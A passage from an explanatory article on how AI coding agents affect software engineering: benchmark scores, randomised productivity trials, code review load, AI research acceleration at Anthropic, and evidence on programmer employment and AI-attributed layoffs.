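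Scores have risen quickly since then. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* later listed Claude Opus 5 at 63.5% on diagnosis and Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.1% on connecting services. On a newer leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.6% on both halves combined, up from 40.5% for the leader in March. Some of the rise may come from a change in grading, because Mercor now describes using a language model to grade the work, while Kottamasu and colleagues ranked models by tests alone. Even so, the March figures are badly out of date as a limit on what AI can do in production.

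APEX-SWE tests diagnosis rather than running a live system. In the case of the clinic whose patients got offers at five in the morning, somebody has already noticed and summarised the problem for the benchmark agent, which has to find the code that uses the wrong time zone. At the dental company, the engineer on duty first has to decide whether to switch off offers at that clinic or at all five. Switching them all off is safer for patients' sleep but leaves slots empty. After the repair, she has to check that offers are going out at the right time and that nobody has lost an appointment. The benchmark agent can't wake any patients, so its score doesn't show how carefully it would act on a live system.

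### Will stronger models take over this work?

The trend supports people who think AI will replace programmers. Within about a year, agents went from passing 40% of the tests on *NL2Repo-Bench* to 75%, and their best score on diagnosing production problems doubled in less time. Clarifying requirements also looks less like a uniquely human skill when a cheap model can raise its score from 6% to 49% by asking a client some questions. An agent could interview every receptionist at every clinic, which no company would pay an engineer to do.

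Agents also change how people discover what they want. Breaux and Singhal point out that prototypes now take so little effort to build that a team can make several and let the client choose. The clinic owner who can't describe a fair refund policy might recognise one after trying three versions of the booking page. This partly avoids the problem of tacit knowledge, because the client only has to react to a prototype.

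The same review gives a reason to expect new problems as agents write more of the code. Developers often discover missing requirements while coding. An engineer working on refunds would soon notice that a patient who moves an appointment hasn't cancelled it, and she would ask what happens to the deposit. An agent may notice this too, but it may also choose an answer without asking. Breaux and Singhal expect developers to understand requirements less deeply as they hand over more coding to agents. They want agents to make such choices visible so that people can review them, which would help only if people do so.

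Another argument, made in Mercor's *Will AI replace software engineers?*, is that a person must decide whether a change is safe to ship because AI can't reliably accept responsibility for what happens in production. Mercor makes its money from human experts and benefits if they remain necessary, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If billing software charges 4,000 patients twice, the clinics using it will want to deal with a company that can refund them and be sued.

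This argument applies to fewer engineering jobs than it seems to. The refund policy should always have been the clinic owner's decision. She could also decide what happens when the card company's system goes down, if an agent explained the options clearly. An engineer is needed when a person must understand the system to see what is at stake, such as when deciding whether to run an update that rewrites every appointment record. The newest models are only borderline acceptable on METR's judgment tasks, which is a reason not to leave such decisions to an agent yet.

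Companies can give AI agents authority gradually, and how much they give will probably depend more on the harm a mistake could do than on the type of work. The dental company might let an agent pause texts to one clinic at night without waking anybody, because the worst outcome is a few empty appointment slots. But it might still require the agent to wake an engineer before changing the payment records, even if the agent has been right the last 50 times.

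## Do AI tools make programmers faster and get more software shipped?

AI tools now probably make most programmers faster, but the amount of finished software has grown much less than the amount of code. At one company that set out to double its output with AI, pull requests per developer roughly doubled. In a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, adopting AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

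Benchmark scores don't show whether AI tools make programmers faster or get more software shipped, because the agents in benchmarks work alone. On the job, an engineer chooses which tasks to give an agent, checks the results and fixes any mistakes. Whether this saves time depends partly on how easy the failures are to spot, so an agent that fails half its tasks can save time while one that fails a tenth of them wastes it.

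### A slowdown in early 2025

The best-known trial found that AI made programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

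Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

The trial's main strength is that the developers defined each task before the coin flip. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, and AI can increase all of these without more work getting done, for example by writing wordier code. Some laboratory experiments had found large speed-ups, including 56% for building a very basic web server, but that is a small, self-contained job that appears many times in models' training data. Becker and colleagues also counted the time developers spent on changes reviewers asked for, so a quick but careless patch didn't count as fast.

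The 19% slowdown comes from developers who knew a large, mature codebase very well and used tools that are now more than a year and a half old. Fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. The confidence interval for the extra time ran from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same developers. The result doesn't describe AI in late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates, which were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

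### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

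METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing that the coin flip might forbid AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and 4 hours 45 minutes with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. Using AI for everything would cut her total time almost in half, from 80 hours to 42. If she keeps the two big tasks out of METR's trial, METR would measure a saving of 5%.

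The keenest users of AI may not join METR's study, and METR made refusing easier by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent was running.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger TFD reanalysed the data to estimate how much this selection matters. AI reduced task time by about 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour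 a large effect, but even 20% would be too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that shrinks from 20 hours to two.

Nobody appears to have published a later randomised trial, so there are no published randomised results for agents released during 2026. METR has considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back their best tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might agree to take part.

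METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about their use of AI between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might hardly matter to the project.

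Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### A company that set out to double its output

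Company records don't rely on memory, and they include people who refuse to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use.

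He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company had reached its target, but AI may not have caused the whole increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among other developers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36 after adopting AI, while the other developers go from 20 to 24. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.8 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.8 divided by 1.2, or a factor of 1.5.

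The main estimate was a factor of 1.46. The true effect could be as high as 2.09, because AI may also have caused some of the increase that all developers shared, for example by reviewing everyone's code. It could also be lower than 1.46, because developers decided when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more because they have more to do. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, but some of that difference probably has causes other than AI.

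The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. They submitted more features and bug fixes, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI can make pull requests longer without making them more useful, and the company's records don't show how much its customers valued the new features.

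The gain depended heavily on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, while the increase in older ones was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. It also suggests that a start-up writing new software will get more out of AI than a bank maintaining old systems, although the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages.

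Experience seems to matter less than it did to how much programmers gain from AI. *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, from Utrecht University, reports that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that all of the gain went to experienced people. Another study found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. In that study, managers gained the most, perhaps because AI let people who had stopped writing code start again.

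Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7.

### Who reads the extra code?

The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

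Human reviews also became more cursory. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while a human still approved about half without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other work, after adjusting for size. Programmers were writing code faster, but more of the waiting now happened at review.

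The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes didn't rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert a change only when somebody notices the fault and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. A patch that copies a rule into five places works when it is merged, so nobody would revert it. He and colleagues also found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change, although they couldn't check whether a fix touched the same files. The GitHub study described earlier, which compared agents with people across many projects, did find more later fixes to agents' work.

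Other organisations show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after an adjustment to keep a few prolific contributors from dominating the average. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was only about 50% even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents don't explain all of the difference.

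Skipping human review can be sensible when a mistake would do little harm, but busy reviewers may also approve risky changes without reading them.

### From lines of code to finished software

Customers can't use the code in a merged pull request until it comes out in a release, a numbered version that the project publishes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed developers' work from lines of code through to releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

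The study covered three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect of all three on each stage of the work.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Change after adoption | How the count can mislead |
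|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many | AI may use more lines to do the same thing |
| Files edited | 3.9 times | A one-word edit counts as much as a new design |
| Commits | 2.8 times | Developers can save the same work in smaller pieces |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | The project may reject them |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | Some are experiments that nobody finishes |
| Releases | 1.3 times | One release may contain a single fix and another 50 features |

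The last row could understate the benefit. A team that publishes a new version every month makes 12 releases a year, however much it puts into each one. Many companies update their websites continuously without publishing releases on GitHub. The study also leaves out software that businesses build for their own use, so these release counts wouldn't change if AI helped the dental company finish its waiting list in half the time.

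Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and slightly on Google Play. It has hardly changed on SourceForge, an older site for downloading software. But Demirer and colleagues estimated from ratings and downloads that total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest number of users.

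The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. People also have limited time for apps, so a better calendar might just take users from a worse one. Demirer and colleagues found little evidence that people were switching to niche apps that suited them better. But these figures cover only new apps, and many engineers spend their time improving software that already has users.

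### How much can one faster stage help?

A large gain in coding speed can become a small gain overall because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a job takes 40 hours, of which coding takes 12, or 30%. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, it takes four hours. The other 28 hours don't change, so the whole job takes 32 hours, and the team finishes it 1.25 times as fast (40 ÷ 32).

In general, if coding is a share *f* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast:

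```
overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 - f) + f/s)
```

Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team would be only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

This calculation assumes that the other stages take as long as before. If checking and correcting the AI's code adds four hours, the job takes 36 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.11 times. If AI instead makes the other 28 hours of work 1.25 times as fast, the job takes 26.4 hours and the speed-up rises to 1.52 times. The result also depends on what counts as coding. In one of the earlier time-use studies, coding takes 44% of the time if it includes debugging, testing and review, and tripling the speed of all that work would make the team about 1.4 times as fast.

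It also assumes that every piece of work needs the same mix of coding and other work. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points to evidence against this. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to be half of their work, and every project still needed as much non-coding work as before, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code, so they must have moved towards work that uses more code.

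The disagreement is about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, while Kwa argues that Anthropic's figures imply at least 0.5 and uses 1 as a starting point. If code and other work matter equally and the amount of other work stays fixed, the formulas are:

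```
elasticity 0.25:  output = (0.5 × code^(-3) + 0.5 × other^(-3))^(-1/3)
elasticity 1:     output = code^0.5 × other^0.5
```

If the elasticity is 0.25, tripling the amount of code raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. If the elasticity is 1, tripling the code raises output by 73%, and eight times as much code raises it by 183%.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. This estimate depends on the new code being nearly as useful as the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for this could lower Kwa's estimate to about two. People at METR also generate a lot of barely useful code that they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks. Some of Kwa's colleagues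 disagree with the analysis.

Demirer and colleagues have the stronger evidence about typical developers, because they counted releases, while Kwa inferred output from the amount of code. But Demirer's data come from public projects, where many developers used weaker tools than Anthropic's staff. Kwa's argument is a good reason not to treat 1.43 as a permanent limit.

### Faster AI research at Anthropic

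The most striking evidence of a large gain comes from Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

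The estimate relies partly on benchmark scores, combined in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), growth on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

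Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it took no payment from Anthropic. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help most in judging whether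 other companies can expect similar gains.

If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If coding is only 30% of the work and the rest is unchanged, even instant coding would make progress only 1.43 times as fast, so faster coding can't explain the increase. Coding may be a larger share of AI research, AI may be speeding up other parts of it, or researchers may have switched to projects that use more code. All three are plausible at a company whose staff can use its newest models before anyone else.

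An AI company also has an unusual advantage, because a computer can grade much of what METR measured. When Anthropic trains a better model, it can see the improvement in benchmark scores within days. If the dental company's agents built five versions of the deposit system in a week, its engineers would still have to wait for the clinics to try them and choose one.

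## Have companies replaced software engineers with AI?

Companies have not replaced software engineers with AI in large numbers so far. The number of Americans in programming jobs was still growing in early 2026, and the best-known layoffs linked to AI have other plausible causes. But growth has slowed sharply since late 2022, and employment has fallen among young developers while rising among older ones. AI is probably one reason, though researchers can't yet say how much of the change it explains.

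### Jobs and job adverts

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, uses a monthly government survey to track about 5.8 million "coders", a broad group that includes software developers, web developers and database administrators. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

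The change is much larger among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP that cover at least 3.5 million full-time workers a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed jobs about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

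Those groups also include occupations such as customer service. Batycka (2026), in *AI News*, gives figures for developers alone from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of those aged 30 and over had grown by 6% to 12%.

Job adverts for software developers recovered somewhat from early 2025. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, US adverts for developers rose by almost 15% between February 2025 and June 2026, while adverts in general fell by 7%. Developer adverts were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in the latest year, so the recovery did little for beginners. The recovery may also have ended, since *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled.

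Job adverts are a weaker measure than payrolls, because a company can advertise a job and never fill it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI makes this more common by making adverts easier to write.

### Why hiring would slow before layoffs began

A company that needs fewer engineers can usually shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 100 engineers and 12 leave each year. If it hires only four a year, it will have 84 after two years. It pays no severance, and the engineers who remain still know how its systems work.

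Such a policy hurts beginners most, because they still need to be hired. This fits the payroll data, which show that since 2022 young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but companies have cut back on hiring them more than on hiring other young workers. This doesn't prove that AI is responsible, since any slowdown in hiring hurts beginners most.

Slower hiring doesn't prove that AI is already doing the work, either. As Crane and Soto point out, a company that expects AI to replace some labour soon may stop hiring before its productivity has risen. It may want to avoid recruiting engineers it would have to dismiss a few months later.

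The low number of layoffs may also reflect the state of the economy. Joseph Briggs of the investment bank Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A month later, Lichtenberg reported that Goldman considered the wave of AI layoffs delayed and expected another year of little hiring and little firing (2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

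### Separating AI from everything else that happened in 2022

ChatGPT's effect on the hiring of programmers is hard to isolate because three other changes around the time of its release could have slowed hiring on their own. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a tax change that year made software development more expensive for many US companies, and technology companies had already hired heavily during the pandemic.

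Crane and Soto compare coders with their colleagues. Suppose a bank's other staff grow by 5%, from 900 to 945. If nothing has affected coders in particular, its 100 coders should become 105. If there are only 102, something specific to coders must explain the three missing jobs. Using this method across industries, Crane and Soto found that coder employment has grown about three percentage points a year less than it would have on its earlier path, a shortfall of roughly 500,000 jobs after three years. They don't claim that AI destroyed those jobs, partly because many would-be coders will have found other work.

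The method assumes that high interest rates or weak demand shrink every occupation in an industry equally. That is doubtful if companies had overhired engineers in particular. The tax change also affected developers more than other staff, but the slowdown appears in industries with few coders too, which is reassuring. The result is also somewhat fragile. About half of Crane and Soto's estimates lost statistical significance when they made their definition of "coder" about 25% narrower or broader.

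Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations in the payroll data, comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

- **Interest rates.** Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the gap at about 18 percentage points.
- **Pandemic hiring.** Employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed in the pandemic, and was back at its old relative level by November 2022. It then fell another 17 points. If companies had only been undoing their pandemic hiring, the fall should have stopped at the old level.
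- **Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to about nine points. This could mean that graduates' jobs have troubles unrelated to AI, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

The declines also occurred mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than as an aid, a pattern that interest rates don't obviously explain.

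Other data suggest a smaller effect. In a large national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about two points, compared with 13 in the ADP data, although the two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT came out. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. However, the study covers graduates in all fields, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop doesn't count as unemployed.

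### Block, Snap and Intuit

In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller teams, and pointed to better models released in late 2025. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites later reporting that Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Block, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone but that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". She turned down a 75% raise and left. Takeda put the cut at 40% of the workforce, which probably still left Block larger than it was before the pandemic.

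Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been campaigning for lower costs, and Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. AI may have made the cuts easier to carry out, but if it had been the main cause, Snap would probably have cut programmers throughout the company. Instead, about 150 of the jobs were in various roles in a single division, augmented reality.

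Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May along with deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Many reporters connected the two. The chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management and jobs that mostly involved coordination. Outsiders can't check that statement or Dorsey's.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they found a similar mismatch in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined, though they don't list all the stories. Both are Princeton computer scientists who have long argued that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. They accept that some software workers have lost their jobs indirectly because of AI. For example, the website Stack Overflow has laid off staff because people now take their programming questions to AI instead.

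### How many layoffs do companies blame on AI?

Companies give different answers to different audiences, but in filings with New York State, almost none have attributed mass layoffs to AI or other automation. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and then to specify whether the technology was AI. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, in a notice covering 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2%.

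Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from *Harvard Business Review* of more than 1,000 executives around the world. In it, 21% said they had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

Both results could be accurate. A company that lets people go because it expects AI to improve hasn't automated their jobs, so it could honestly leave New York's box empty. The filings also don't record jobs that a company leaves vacant. But executives have reasons to distort their answers. Ticking the box doesn't benefit a company and might bring bad publicity, while blaming AI in public can make a struggling company look modern. In another survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people react better to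 that than to an explanation citing financial trouble.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies publicly attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is an average of about 5,000 a month, but the October figure was only about 1,200, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. The count includes layoffs that companies attributed to AI even if AI wasn't the real cause, and leaves out layoffs caused by AI if companies didn't mention it. It also covers all occupations, as do the New York filings and the executive survey, so none of the three shows how many software engineers lost their jobs.

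### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies haven't replaced software engineers because AI speeds up only the middle of the job. They compare software work to a sandwich, with deciding what to build at the top, executing the plan in the middle, and delivering software that somebody has checked and will answer for at the bottom. AI has already saved most of the time it can in the middle layer, so they argue that even instant, perfect coding would change little. Software releases have risen only slightly compared with the large increase in new code, which supports their argument.

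They expect the outer layers to stay thick even as AI improves. Once every company can use AI to make a certain decision well, doing so no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. For example, if AI can design a good booking page for any dental software company, the companies will compete on other decisions, such as which clinics to serve. At the other end, customers and courts want a person to be responsible, and societies can pass laws that continue to require this.

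Narayanan and Kapoor also expect cheaper software to increase demand for engineers, because people will want much more software. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), from TPRI, a research group at Boston University, makes a similar argument but warns that occupations where demand has less room to grow could lose many jobs.

The more labour AI saves, the more demand for software has to grow to keep engineers employed. If AI cuts the engineering hours in each feature by 20%, customers have to order 25% more features to keep the same number of engineers busy. If it cuts them by 90%, customers have to order ten times as many. A tenfold increase is conceivable, because demand for software has grown enormously since the 1950s, but it would have to happen quickly to prevent job losses.

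Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. Under that comparison, companies could still need fewer workers overall, since a building site with a crane needs an operator but fewer people to carry bricks.

In November 2026 the two set out a broader position with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

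### What if the next models are different?

The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that they treat some limits of current AI as permanent features of the job. They expect people to keep checking code partly because today's AI is too unreliable to trust without supervision, but that could change. Agents are already improving at some of the work around coding, such as questioning clients and diagnosing production failures.

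Current employment figures are also weak evidence about the effects of future AI systems, or even the newest ones. Coding agents became widespread only in 2025, and the ADP data end in June 2026, before the release of the strongest current models. Companies also need time to test a tool and reorganise around it. Employment data from 2026 could therefore look much the same whether AI replaces most engineers in 2029 or never does.

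Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. If he is right, AI will soon be able to do nearly everything a software engineer does, including making many of the decisions.

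Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date for full automation, with a median estimate of 2040. But he also gave about a 20% chance that the change Patel expects will come sooner, with AI improving itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

Patel's evidence from mathematics is weaker for software engineering because a computer often can't check whether an engineering decision was good. Neither forecast is about employment, and companies may take years to use what AI can do.

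The next recession may provide better evidence than another year of growth. Companies will probably lay off engineers then whether or not AI can do their work, so the layoffs alone won't show much. Whether companies hire engineers again when their customers return will be more informative.
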